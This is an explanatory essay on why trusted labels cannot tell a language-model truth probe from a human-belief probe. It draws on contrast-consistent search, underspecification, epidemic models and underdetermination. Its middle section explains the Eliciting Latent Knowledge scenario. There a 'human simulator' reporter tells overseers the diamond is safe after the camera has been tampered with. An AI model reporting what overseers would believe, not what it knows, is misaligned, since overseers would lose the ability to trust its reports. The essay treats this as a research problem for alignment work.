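# Choosing between a truth probe and a human-belief probe when the labels fit both: lessons from underspecification and empirically equivalent theories

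## Why trusted labels can leave a truth probe and a belief probe tied

A language model is a neural network that processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Some activations vary with properties that a person would recognise, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether a statement is true. A property that someone can read from the activations is called a feature, and the small classifier that reads it is called a probe. Most probes are linear, which means they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the products, and output yes or no depending on whether the sum passes a threshold.

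A researcher needs examples with known answers to train a probe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to neuroscience, where researchers fit similar classifiers to brain scans, and describes how Bürger and colleagues applied it to truth. They ran true and false statements through a model, recorded the activations at intermediate layers, and fitted a linear classifier to the true-or-false labels. The classifier separated the statements well in the early to middle layers. A model can therefore output a falsehood while its activations still distinguish the true answer from the false one, which is the main reason to want a truth probe.

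A good score does not show what a probe has learned, though. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. Probes trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements about numbers scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish translations. A classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.49, so the probes had picked up something more general than phrasing. But when trained on one kind of comparison and tested on the other, the probe for a model with 13 billion parameters scored 0.07, far worse than guessing. A likely explanation is that a "larger than" statement is true exactly when its first number is bigger, so a probe could fit every label by detecting either truth or a bigger first number.

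That confusion is easy to clear up because anyone can write and label "smaller than" statements. Separating a truth feature from a human-belief feature is harder. A truth feature tracks the model's best estimate of whether a statement is true, while a human-belief feature tracks whether people with some stated information would believe it. Both are useful to a language model because it learns from text that people wrote.

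There is some evidence that models represent belief separately from truth. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on two models of about seven billion parameters, using stories in which a character holds a false belief. The probes could read both what an all-knowing observer would believe and what the character would believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods they did not, and found that its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. The experimenters in both studies could label truth and belief separately because they knew more than the people whose beliefs they were probing. Nobody knows more than the best-informed people alive, so experimenters can't separate truth from those people's beliefs in this way.

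### Finding candidates without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to look for a truth feature without labels. For each yes-or-no question $q_i$, the researcher writes one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and records the model's activations on both. One obvious difference between the texts is the final word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activations from those of each "Yes" text, and the average "No" activations from those of each "No" text. A linear probe then maps each text's activations to a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the text is true, written $p_i^+$ for the "Yes" text and $p_i^-$ for the "No" text.

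Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the sum of two penalties small, averaged over all the questions:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\left(p_i^+,\, p_i^-\right)^2$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. On its own, this term would allow a useless probe that answers 0.5 to everything. The confidence term discourages that solution by penalizing the probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The consistency term is 0 both for a probe that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 and for one that assigns 0.5 and 0.5, but the confidence term is 0.01 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

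Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. It also remained accurate when Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This badly affected only one model, UnifiedQA. The accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The two penalties don't determine which side means "true", since a probe with every answer reversed can score just as well. Burns and colleagues chose whichever orientation gave the higher accuracy.

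They hoped that few features other than truth would pass the consistency test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the penalties alone give no reason to expect this. For any yes-or-no property $h$ of questions, a probe with $p_i^+ = h(q_i)$ and $p_i^- = 1 - h(q_i)$ makes both penalties exactly zero. Informed human belief passes as easily as truth does, because people who believe a statement generally disbelieve its negation. The theorem shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express some of them, and training may never reach others.

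Which feature CCS returns must then be found by experiment, and it tends to be a prominent one. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) analysed the two penalties separately and found that the confidence term, besides blocking the 0.5 solution, pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary most. In an earlier example of this, Farquhar and colleagues added a line to each film review stating that a character named Alice thought it positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. They introduced her as an expert with whom everyone agrees. Probes trained by CCS and by two simpler unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This looks as if the probes found a belief feature instead of a truth feature, but Farquhar and colleagues noted that the probe may only have detected whether the word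 in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer.

### Burns's plan: list the candidates, then choose

In December 2022, Collin Burns, the first author of the CCS paper, proposed a plan for future models that know more than people do. He expected such a model to represent only a few "truth-like" features: what is actually true, what a human would say, and perhaps one or two more. A researcher could use something like CCS to find one feature, then repeat the search for others uncorrelated with those already found until the list was complete. The researcher would still have to choose from the list, because Burns did not assume that CCS alone would pick out the truth.

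Burns measured the size of that job in bits. Each bit is a yes-or-no answer that halves the list, so $N$ candidates need $\log_2 N$ bits. He usually imagined that one to three bits would remain, or two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would probably not be very different. He also suggested a way to get the bit that separates truth from human belief. On questions too hard for any person, a human-belief feature should stay near "don't know", while a truth feature should give a confident answer. This works where informed people would be unsure. If they would be confident and wrong, both features give confident answers, so confidence doesn't distinguish them.

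Farquhar and colleagues disputed the premise that the list is short. Much of the text on the internet depends on who wrote it, so it is useful for a model to represent the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous individuals. In a post published alongside their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues added that choosing might be hard even from a short list, because the limited set of answers people know may not distinguish the candidates. This second objection is more serious for anyone who has labels, and it applies even if Burns was right about everything else and exactly two candidates remain.

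### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, gave the clearest statement of the problem a year before CCS. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and many mechanisms that no person knows how to operate well. A predictor takes in the camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and it outputs the video that the camera would record next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos look good to them.

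The weakness is that some actions lead to a good video even though the diamond is missing. For example, a thief could put a picture in front of the lens. The predictor must somehow represent this tampering to predict what the camera will show, so the information is inside it. The natural remedy is to add a second output, called a reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" using the predictor's internal computation. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in scenes they can't follow.

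Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that this training could produce. They modeled both the predictor and the human as reasoning with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which.

The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor tracks what occupies every point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault.

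The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has inferred and uses only the video and the actions to compute what a person who saw them would conclude.

In a scene with a hidden fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. In the training scenes they never differ, because people understood those scenes completely. Training compares reporters by their loss, the average penalty for wrong answers:

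$$L(R) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(R(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a scene, $y_i$ is the human label and $R(x_i)$ is the reporter's answer. For given scenes and labels, the loss depends only on these answers, so two reporters that give the same answers on all $n$ scenes have the same loss, however differently they arrive at them. This can happen even if the labelers make no mistakes. Mistakes make things worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so gets the lower loss. Christiano and colleagues also considered richer training data and penalties on the human simulator, but argued that nothing they tried was enough in the worst case. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the same distinction to frame its training method.

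A linear probe is much weaker than a reporter, because it can only weigh numbers that the model has already computed and can't simulate a person itself. So the problem carries over to probes only if the model linearly represents what informed people would believe. The studies of story characters and past eras make that plausible, but they don't establish it for today's best-informed people.

### Why more labels do not help

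Write $T(q)$ for the answer that the truth feature gives to question $q$, and $H(q)$ for the answer that the human-belief feature gives. Someone has trained a probe that fits the trusted labels, meaning labels from people able to check the answer. Two hypotheses about the probe remain: it reads $T$, or it reads $H$. Let $D$ be the full record of the probe's answers set against the labels. Bayes' rule, in the odds form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains, gives

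$$\frac{P(\text{reads } T \mid D)}{P(\text{reads } H \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{reads } T)}{P(\text{reads } H)} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{reads } T)}{P(D \mid \text{reads } H)}$$

The left side is the posterior odds, meaning the odds after seeing the record. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each hypothesis makes the record. On this account of evidence, data can change the odds only through the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* derives this point from the same rule.

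Suppose $T(q) = H(q)$ for every labelled question. Both hypotheses then predict the same answers from the probe and therefore give the record the same probability. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

Suppose a probe reports its feature correctly 98% of the time, whichever feature that is, with independent errors. The researcher initially thinks a human-belief feature is three times as likely as a truth feature, so the odds of truth are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The researcher then collects 100 trusted labels, and the probe matches 98 of them. If the probe reads $T$, the probability of that exact sequence of matches and mismatches is $0.98^{98} \times 0.02^{2}$, or about $5.5 \times 10^{-5}$. The probability is the same if the probe reads $H$, so the odds are still 1 to 3.

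The researcher then spends heavily to bring the total to 10,000 labels, and the probe matches 9,800 of them. Each hypothesis now gives the record the same probability, roughly $2 \times 10^{-426}$, so the ratio is still 1 and the probability of truth is still 25%.

The labels do count against some other hypotheses. If the probe read something unrelated to the answers and matched each label with probability 1/2, the first 100 labels would have a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. They therefore favour either of the other two hypotheses over this one by a factor of about $7 \times 10^{25}$. Labels also show which side of a CCS probe means "true", because a probe and its reverse disagree on every question. In Burns's terms, a label contributes towards a choice only when the candidates disagree about it. Each label on which $T$ and $H$ agree adds $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, however many such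 labels there are.

A single label known to be correct would provide far more evidence if it were on a question where $T$ and $H$ differ. If the probe matches that label, the likelihood ratio is $0.98 / 0.02 = 49$, so the odds move from 1:3 to 49:3 and the probability of truth rises from 25% to 94%.

Labels that separate the truth feature $T$ from the human-belief feature $H$ are scarce because a trusted label exists only where somebody was able to check the question. $T$ agrees with the label if the check was sound, and $H$ agrees with it if $H$ tracks what people with the checker's information would believe. So $T$ and $H$ coincide on every correctly labelled question, and drawing more questions from the same source cannot change that. To separate them, a labeler needs some information that the people whose beliefs $H$ tracks do not have.

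The calculation assumes that the probe would be equally reliable under both hypotheses, which could be wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, in discussing the story experiments, that models' representations of other people's beliefs shift with irrelevant changes of wording, while their representations of an all-knowing observer's view stay fairly stable. If a researcher knew in advance that a belief probe would match 95% of labels and a truth probe 99%, the match rate would be evidence about which one they had. But nobody has measured those rates for informed belief, and measuring them would require already knowing which probe was which.

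### What does not follow

The argument establishes that the labels do not decide between the two readings. It does not establish that training will pick the wrong one. Equal loss leaves the outcome to other things, such as which feature is more prominent or easier to express as a weighted sum, and Christiano and colleagues said only that it was not obvious which reporter training would find. The experiments point both ways. In the Alice study the stated opinion won. In a subtler version, where Alice's earlier answers implied that she would always get questions about companies wrong, almost half of the CCS probes followed her and the rest mostly gave the correct topic, though they differed only in their random starting weights. Farquhar and colleagues also looked for probes that had latched on to the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, and mostly found inconsistent probes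 of low accuracy. (They still put about 90 to 95% on their original hypothesis, and suspected a weak model or a bug.)

More recent tests give more reason for worry, but they don't make failure certain. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method tracked leaning more closely. Yet in the same study, a probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers did well at telling safe computer commands from malicious ones, at least on the larger of two models, where it scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

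Other evidence may still decide between the probes, even though the labels have a likelihood ratio of 1. The labels also leave the prior odds unchanged, so any good reason to favor one probe at the start still counts. Burns's "don't know" test is one attempt to find other evidence, using the probes' confidence on questions that have no labels. Farquhar and colleagues, who put the chance that CCS would directly help alignment below 5%, said that another kind of evidence would be a demonstration, from a model's internal mechanisms, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of the agents it simulates.

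## Underspecification: equally accurate predictors that diverge on new data

The tie between a truth probe and a human-belief probe is a special case of a problem that machine-learning researchers already knew from other systems. They usually judge a predictor (any trained system that maps inputs to answers) by its accuracy on held-out data. This data comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. A good held-out score rules out that the predictor merely memorised its examples. But if two different rules give the same answers on everything from that source, researchers can't tell from the score which one the predictor learned.

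D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this problem underspecification and looked for it in image recognition, medicine, genetics and language. (They first posted the work as a preprint of the same title in 2020.) Their definition concerns a whole pipeline, meaning the full procedure that someone follows to train and validate a predictor. The pipeline starts from a class of possible predictors $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear probes on one layer of a language model, and looks for one with a low risk:

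$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),\, y)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution that both the training and the held-out examples come from. The risk is like the reporter's loss, except that it averages the penalty $\ell$ over all the examples that this source could produce. Many predictors may come about equally close to the lowest possible risk. D'Amour and colleagues write $\mathcal{F}^*$ for this near-optimal set. With $\epsilon$ standing for a difference too small to matter, it is

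$$\mathcal{F}^* = \left\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \epsilon \right\}$$

A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. Some tolerance $\epsilon$ is unavoidable in practice. If a predictor is right 95% of the time, its measured accuracy on 10,000 held-out examples has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so a gap of 0.1 points between two predictors is little evidence that one is more accurate.

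Underspecification is harmless if all the members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ behave alike wherever people use them. It becomes a problem when they diverge on inputs from another source. One member may then do what its developers want while another does not, and selecting by held-out score does not favor the first. Which one the pipeline returns depends on things that developers usually treat as details, such as the random seed, the number used to generate every random choice in training.

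### When the best score belongs to the wrong predictor

A predictor with a good score can also fail for a different reason, which D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure. Their example is skin cancer. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with surgical ink before they photograph it, so ink in a training photo is a sign that the mole may be malignant. Suppose a predictor can reach 90% accuracy using the mole's appearance alone, and 94% using appearance and ink together. The predictor with the lowest risk then uses the ink, so even a pipeline that works perfectly will return a predictor that does badly in a clinic where nobody marks moles.

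Suppose instead that the mole's appearance already contains all the information the ink could add. A predictor that ignores the ink and one that relies on it can then both reach 94%. This second case is underspecification, because the near-optimal set contains a good predictor but the pipeline has no basis for selecting it over the bad one.

The two failures look different when someone repeats the training. Under structural failure, the runs tend to go wrong in the same way because they all head for the same bad optimum. Under underspecification, the runs can differ from one another. A remedy also affects accuracy differently in the two cases. Forbidding the use of ink lowers held-out accuracy by four points under structural failure, but does not lower it under underspecification.

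Both failures can affect a truth probe. Mistaken labels favour a human-belief probe, just as they favour the human simulator. If 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong because informed people are wrong about those questions, a perfect belief probe matches all 10,000 and a perfect truth probe misses 100. This failure is structural, so adding labels of the same quality makes training more certain to find the belief probe. Removing all 100 mistaken labels replaces the structural failure with a tie, because both probes match the remaining 9,900.

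### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues introduced the problem with a model that has only two unknown numbers. The SIR model divides a population into people who are susceptible to a disease, people who are infectious, and people who have recovered or died. Write $S$ and $I$ for the susceptible and infectious shares of the population. The model has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period of $D$ days:

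$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \frac{I}{D}$$

Early in an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, so $S$ is close to 1. The second equation then becomes

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad I(t) \approx I(0)\, e^{(\beta - 1/D)\,t}$$

The early counts depend on $\beta$ and $D$ only through the difference $\beta - 1/D$. A disease that spreads quickly and lasts a short time can have the same early curve as one that spreads more slowly and lasts longer.

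A disease with $D = 7$ and $\beta = 0.25$ has a growth rate of $0.25 - 1/7 = 0.107$ a day. A second disease, with $D = 28$ and $\beta = 0.143$, has the same growth rate, since $0.143 - 1/28 = 0.107$. In both outbreaks the number of infectious people doubles about every six and a half days.

To find the peaks, divide the second SIR equation by the first, which removes time:

$$\frac{dI}{dS} = -1 + \frac{1}{R_0 S}, \qquad R_0 = \beta D$$

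$R_0$ is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infectious person infects when everyone else is susceptible. As Gog and Hollingsworth (2021), in *Epidemic interventions*, explain, it follows that $S + I - \ln(S)/R_0$ stays constant throughout the epidemic. It starts at 1, because at first $S$ is about 1 and $I$ is about 0. Infections peak when $dI/dt = 0$, which happens at $S = 1/R_0$. Putting that value of $S$ into the constant gives

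$$I_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R_0}{R_0}$$

For the shorter infection, $R_0 = 0.25 \times 7 = 1.75$ and the peak is $1 - 1.560/1.75$, or 10.9% of the population. For the longer one, $R_0 = 0.143 \times 28 = 4$ and the peak is $1 - 2.386/4$, or 40.3%.

| | Shorter infection | Longer infection |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious period $D$ | 7 days | 28 days |
| Transmission rate $\beta$ | 0.25 a day | 0.143 a day |
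| Early growth rate | 0.107 a day | 0.107 a day |
| $R_0$ | 1.75 | 4 |
| Infectious at the peak | 10.9% | 40.3% |
| Infected at some point | 71% | 98% |

The difference matters for hospital planning. *On COVID-19 Modelling* finds that if $R_0 = 4$ and 5% of infectious people need a bed, the country needs beds for 2% of its population at the peak. With the shorter infection, the same 5% assumption gives about 0.5%. The exact percentages hold only for the simplest model, which assumes that the population mixes evenly and that a person's chance of recovering today doesn't depend on how long they have been ill. Tverskoi, Gothard and Rempala (2026), in *Approximating Peak Prevalence in Multistage SIR Epidemics*, note that the simple formula generally fails without those assumptions.

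When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to the early part of an epidemic, the forecast depended on the starting values of $\beta$ and $D$. Drawing those values from a different distribution produced a different range of predicted peaks, and the data gave no reason to prefer one range over the other.

Epidemiologists have met the same difficulty with real diseases. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) describes how infectious periods of 14, 28 and 42 days fit the same early growth if $R_0$ is 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 respectively. Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, simulated 1,000 noisy datasets from one epidemic whose true $R_0$ was 3, and fitted the model to each. The estimates of the transmission and recovery rates lay tightly along a line on which their difference was constant, while the estimates of $R_0$ ran from 1.88 to 5.01.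 This happened even though the data continued until over half the population had been infected. (They chose a high level of noise for illustration.)

Unlike the probe tie, the epidemic tie is only approximate, because the two curves begin to separate as soon as the number of susceptible people starts to fall. When one person in a thousand is infectious, the two outbreaks differ by about 0.4% under the SIR equations. In a city of 10 million, that is 37 people in a count of 10,000, which is less than the random variation of around 100 in such a count. With perfect counts, a researcher could in principle recover both $\beta$ and $D$ before the peak, as Melikechi and colleagues point out.

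Later data can also distinguish between parameter values that fit the early data equally well. In *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) measured how much a researcher could expect to learn on each day of a simulated outbreak. After five days of data, the true growth rate was over 25 times more probable than before. The separate parameters took much longer to learn, and the recovery rate became clear mainly after the peak, when infections decline at roughly that rate. A study that follows patients and records how long they remain infectious would supply $D$ without the wait. Trusted labels have no comparable later stage, so collecting more of them would not distinguish a truth probe from a human-belief probe.

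### Models that differ only in chance choices

An epidemic model with two parameters is easy to analyse, but it doesn't show whether the systems people build have the same problem. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes how the group generally tested for it. They trained several versions of a system on the same data, usually changing only the random seed, and confirmed that all the versions scored about the same on the ordinary test. They then gave each version a stress test, which used inputs chosen to show which rule a predictor had learned. If the versions' results varied more on the stress test than on the ordinary test, the ordinary test had not determined the behaviour that the stress test measured.

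The genetic experiment is the closest to a linear probe, because a genetic risk score predicts a trait from a weighted sum of many genetic variants, each with a small effect. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so within one population one variant can often be used in place of a neighbour. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 risk scores for pressure inside the eye. They grouped related variants into clusters. For each score, they picked one variant at random from each cluster and fitted the weights to data from British participants in a large health study. They then tested the scores on other British participants and on participants outside that group.

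If accuracy in one population were a good guide to accuracy in the other, the two tests would rank the scores in a similar order. The rank correlation between the tests was 0.135, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Picking the best of the 1,000 scores on the British test would have told you almost nothing about which would work best elsewhere. This is probably because different variants are inherited together in different populations, so a stand-in that works in one may not work in another. The result is relevant to probes because the risk scores were simple weighted sums, which shows that underspecification does not require a deep neural network.

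For images, the group trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, using the same training data and settings but different random seeds. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On strongly pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7%. The standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large, so networks that looked interchangeable on ImageNet differed in how well they handled pixelation.

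But the spread was smaller on other tests. The standard deviation was about 0.3 points on photographs with altered brightness and about 0.2 on ObjectNet, a separate collection of everyday objects in unusual positions. The training data evidently constrained some kinds of behaviour much more tightly than others, so a small spread on one stress test is weak evidence that two networks will agree on another.

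The group also trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, again with different seeds. The training photographs came from several types of camera, and one other type was held out for testing. The networks performed similarly on the familiar cameras but varied more on the held-out type. A hospital that bought a new camera could therefore find that its system worked less well than another from the same pipeline, even though the two had similar test scores and the developers had no reason to prefer either.

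D'Amour reports similar results for language models and clinical risk models. The seed affected how sensitive the language models were to information about gender and how sensitive the risk models were to physicians' behaviour. He and his colleagues suspected that the sets of near-optimal predictors for many working systems were much larger than their experiments revealed. That is plausible, because changing the seed explores only the predictors that one training method tends to reach.

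This limitation is serious for probes. Researchers often train a linear probe by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. This problem is convex, which here means that it has a single best solution, which training reaches from any starting point. Fifty runs with different seeds would therefore return the same probe, and their agreement would not be evidence that the labels required that probe. Contrast-consistent search has no such guarantee, and in the subtler version of the Alice experiment, probes that differed only in their starting weights followed different features. Researchers can treat differences between runs as a warning, but the absence of differences is not reassuring when the method could not have produced any.

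### Breiman and the Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) had described much of this two decades earlier. He named the multiplicity of good models after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give conflicting but plausible accounts of the same crime. He asked readers to imagine searching for the best equation that uses five of 30 available variables. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations may fit within 1% of the best. If the equations predict a disease, one might depend mainly on a patient's age and another on blood pressure, and each would suggest a different cause.

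Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data with different random starting weights. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. D'Amour noticed only after finishing the large study that Breiman had already done a small version of it.

Researchers now call the set of near-optimal models a Rashomon set, and they can sometimes list its members. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,000 small decision trees that perform within 1% of the best one on COMPAS, a dataset on whether defendants reoffend. Each tree classifies people through a short series of yes-or-no questions, and the trees use different variables in different ways.

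Breiman was mainly worried about explanation. If several equations fit equally well, a scientist shouldn't treat any one of them as the account of how nature works. D'Amour and colleagues were concerned with behaviour. Even a company with no interest in explanation will care if its system fails on a new camera. A truth probe raises both concerns, because the researcher wants to know what the probe reads and also wants it to give true answers on questions that nobody can check.

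A large Rashomon set also has advantages. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that when many predictors do well, a simple one is likely to be among them, so a user need not give up accuracy to get a predictor people can understand. Similarly, finding a human-belief probe that fits the labels is not evidence that the truth probe is missing. Both may be in the set, and a researcher who has another reason to prefer the truth probe could choose it without losing accuracy on the labels.

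### Which causes more data removes

Whether more labels would help depends on why there are many good predictors in the first place. Parikh sorts the causes into statistical, structural and procedural ones. (His "structural" causes have nothing to do with the structural failure of the skin-cancer example, where the best score belongs to a single bad predictor.)

Statistical causes come from limited, noisy data. A probe on a layer with 4,096 activations has 4,096 weights. With only 1,000 labelled statements, a researcher can change the weights in at least 3,096 independent ways without altering the probe's output on any of those statements. All the resulting probes fit the training data equally well, and adding more statements steadily reduces this freedom. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) describes a related effect, in which even a deterministic method would return a different predictor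 if given a different random sample. This variation also shrinks as the sample grows.

Semenova and colleagues found in 2023 that noise makes the Rashomon set larger, as *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recounts. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* adds that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for problems with little noise. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on the subject, separates the randomness of the world, which no sample can remove, from the error of working with a finite sample, which better data can reduce. Parikh's claim that statistical multiplicity disappears with unlimited data is compatible with this distinction. For example, after a million tosses of a coin, the next toss is still unpredictable, but the coin's bias is known very accurately.

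More data of the same kind cannot remove the structural causes of underspecification. The clearest example is an unobserved variable. Suppose half the patients in a hospital take a drug and 70% of them recover, while 50% of the others do. The patients who took the drug may have been healthier to begin with. Without assumptions about how the two groups differ, the recovery rate if everyone took the drug could be anything from 35% to 85%, because nobody knows how the untreated half would have done with it. Similarly, the rate if no one took it could be anything from 25% to 75%. The drug could therefore change the recovery rate by anything from -40 to +60 percentage points. Records from a million more patients would not narrow this range. Randomly assigning the drug would, because it produces a different kind of data.

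Econometricians call this partial identification. Parikh treats it as the limiting case of the Rashomon effect, in which the tolerance $\epsilon$ is zero and the rival models fit all the observable data equally well. The tie between the truth feature and the human-belief feature is an example, so the theory that less noise means fewer good predictors helps little here. Perfectly clean labels would eliminate many inferior probes, but both the truth probe and the human-belief probe would remain.

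Parikh also counts non-convexity as a structural cause. A neural network's training problem has many separate solutions with similar loss, and they remain separate however much data there is. This cause doesn't apply to a logistic-regression probe, because its training problem is convex, but the probe can still be affected by an unobserved variable, as in the hospital example.

Procedural causes are choices made by the people who build the system, such as stopping training early, restricting the class of predictors, or using a method that cannot reliably find the best one. Parikh discusses the seed experiments under both procedural causes and non-convexity, and admits that it is hard to tell how much multiplicity comes from the method and how much from the problem. Ganesh and colleagues divide developers' choices into arbitrary ones, like the seed, conventional ones, and intentional ones,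 which developers make because they know the effect. Most choices involve some of each. A researcher who uses logistic regression for a truth probe because everyone else does has made a conventional choice, and it may determine which feature the probe reads.

Breiman's remedy was to average many good models, which makes predictions more stable and often more accurate. D'Amour doubts that this solves the underlying problem, because averaging contradictory causal models that fit the same data rarely gives the right answer. In the group's experiments, averaging often improved performance on stress tests, but where the models varied a lot, the average could do worse than the best single model. For example, if a truth probe assigns a statement a probability of 0.95 and a human-belief probe assigns it 0.05, their average is 0.5. A researcher who sees only the average loses the truth probe's correct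 and confident answer on the kind of question they wanted that probe for.

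## Empirically equivalent theories in the philosophy of science

Like two predictors that fit the same labels, two scientific theories can predict the same observations while disagreeing about what the world is made of. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, because the evidence doesn't determine which theory to believe. They have argued for over a century about how often it happens and what a reasonable person should believe when it does. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a textbook example in which someone spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples.

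### What to give up, and what to believe

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that nobody can test a physical hypothesis alone. To get a prediction $O$ from a hypothesis $H$, a physicist must add auxiliary assumptions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ about the instruments, the surroundings and other laws of nature. If $O$ then fails to occur, all that follows is

$$\neg\,(H \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n)$$

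When a prediction fails, at least one of the hypotheses used to derive it is false, but the failure doesn't show which. Philosophers call this holist underdetermination, because the experiment tests the hypotheses as a group.

Astronomers in the nineteenth century saw Uranus stray from the path that Newton's laws predicted. Adams and Le Verrier kept the laws, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and calculated where an eighth would have to be. Astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the Newtonian prediction, so in 1859 Le Verrier predicted another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and this time the fault lay in Newton's theory, which general relativity eventually replaced. Astronomers could not have told from the failed predictions alone that adding a planet would work for Uranus but not for Mercury.

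The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. If you believe that there are brick houses on Elm Street and see none, you can give up the belief, decide that you are on a different street or, as a last resort, decide that you are hallucinating. Larry Laudan objected in 1990 that this shows only what people could believe, not what they could reasonably believe, since ordinary principles of good reasoning exclude most of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, for Quine, those principles are also beliefs that people could revise, so Laudan can't treat them as fixed. That is a fair answer to Laudan, but it makes all reasoning equally open to doubt, so it gives no special reason to distrust scientific theories.

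Contrastive underdetermination starts from the evidence instead of a failed prediction: the same evidence may support several rival theories. Curve fitting is the usual analogy. If a curve $f$ passes through data points at $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then so does

$$g(x) = f(x) + c\,(x - x_1)(x - x_2)\cdots(x - x_n)$$

for any number $c$, because the added term is zero at every data point. One more measurement eliminates all but one value of $c$, but multiplying by one more factor produces a new infinite family that fits the enlarged data. Hoefer and Rosenberg (1994), in *Empirical Equivalence, Underdetermination, and Systems of the World*, reserve the word "underdetermination" for rivalry between theories, and complain that some treatments go wrong by confusing it with holism, which is a doctrine about testing.

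A tie is transient if it lasts only until better evidence arrives, and permanent if no possible evidence could break it. Before 1919, an astronomer could explain Mercury's orbit either by Newton's laws and a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, or by general relativity. But the two theories predicted different amounts of bending for starlight passing the sun, and Arthur Eddington's measurements during the 1919 eclipse favoured general relativity. The tie between a truth feature and a human-belief feature is also transient in principle, since it would end if somebody could check a question on which they differ.

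### Particles and waves of light

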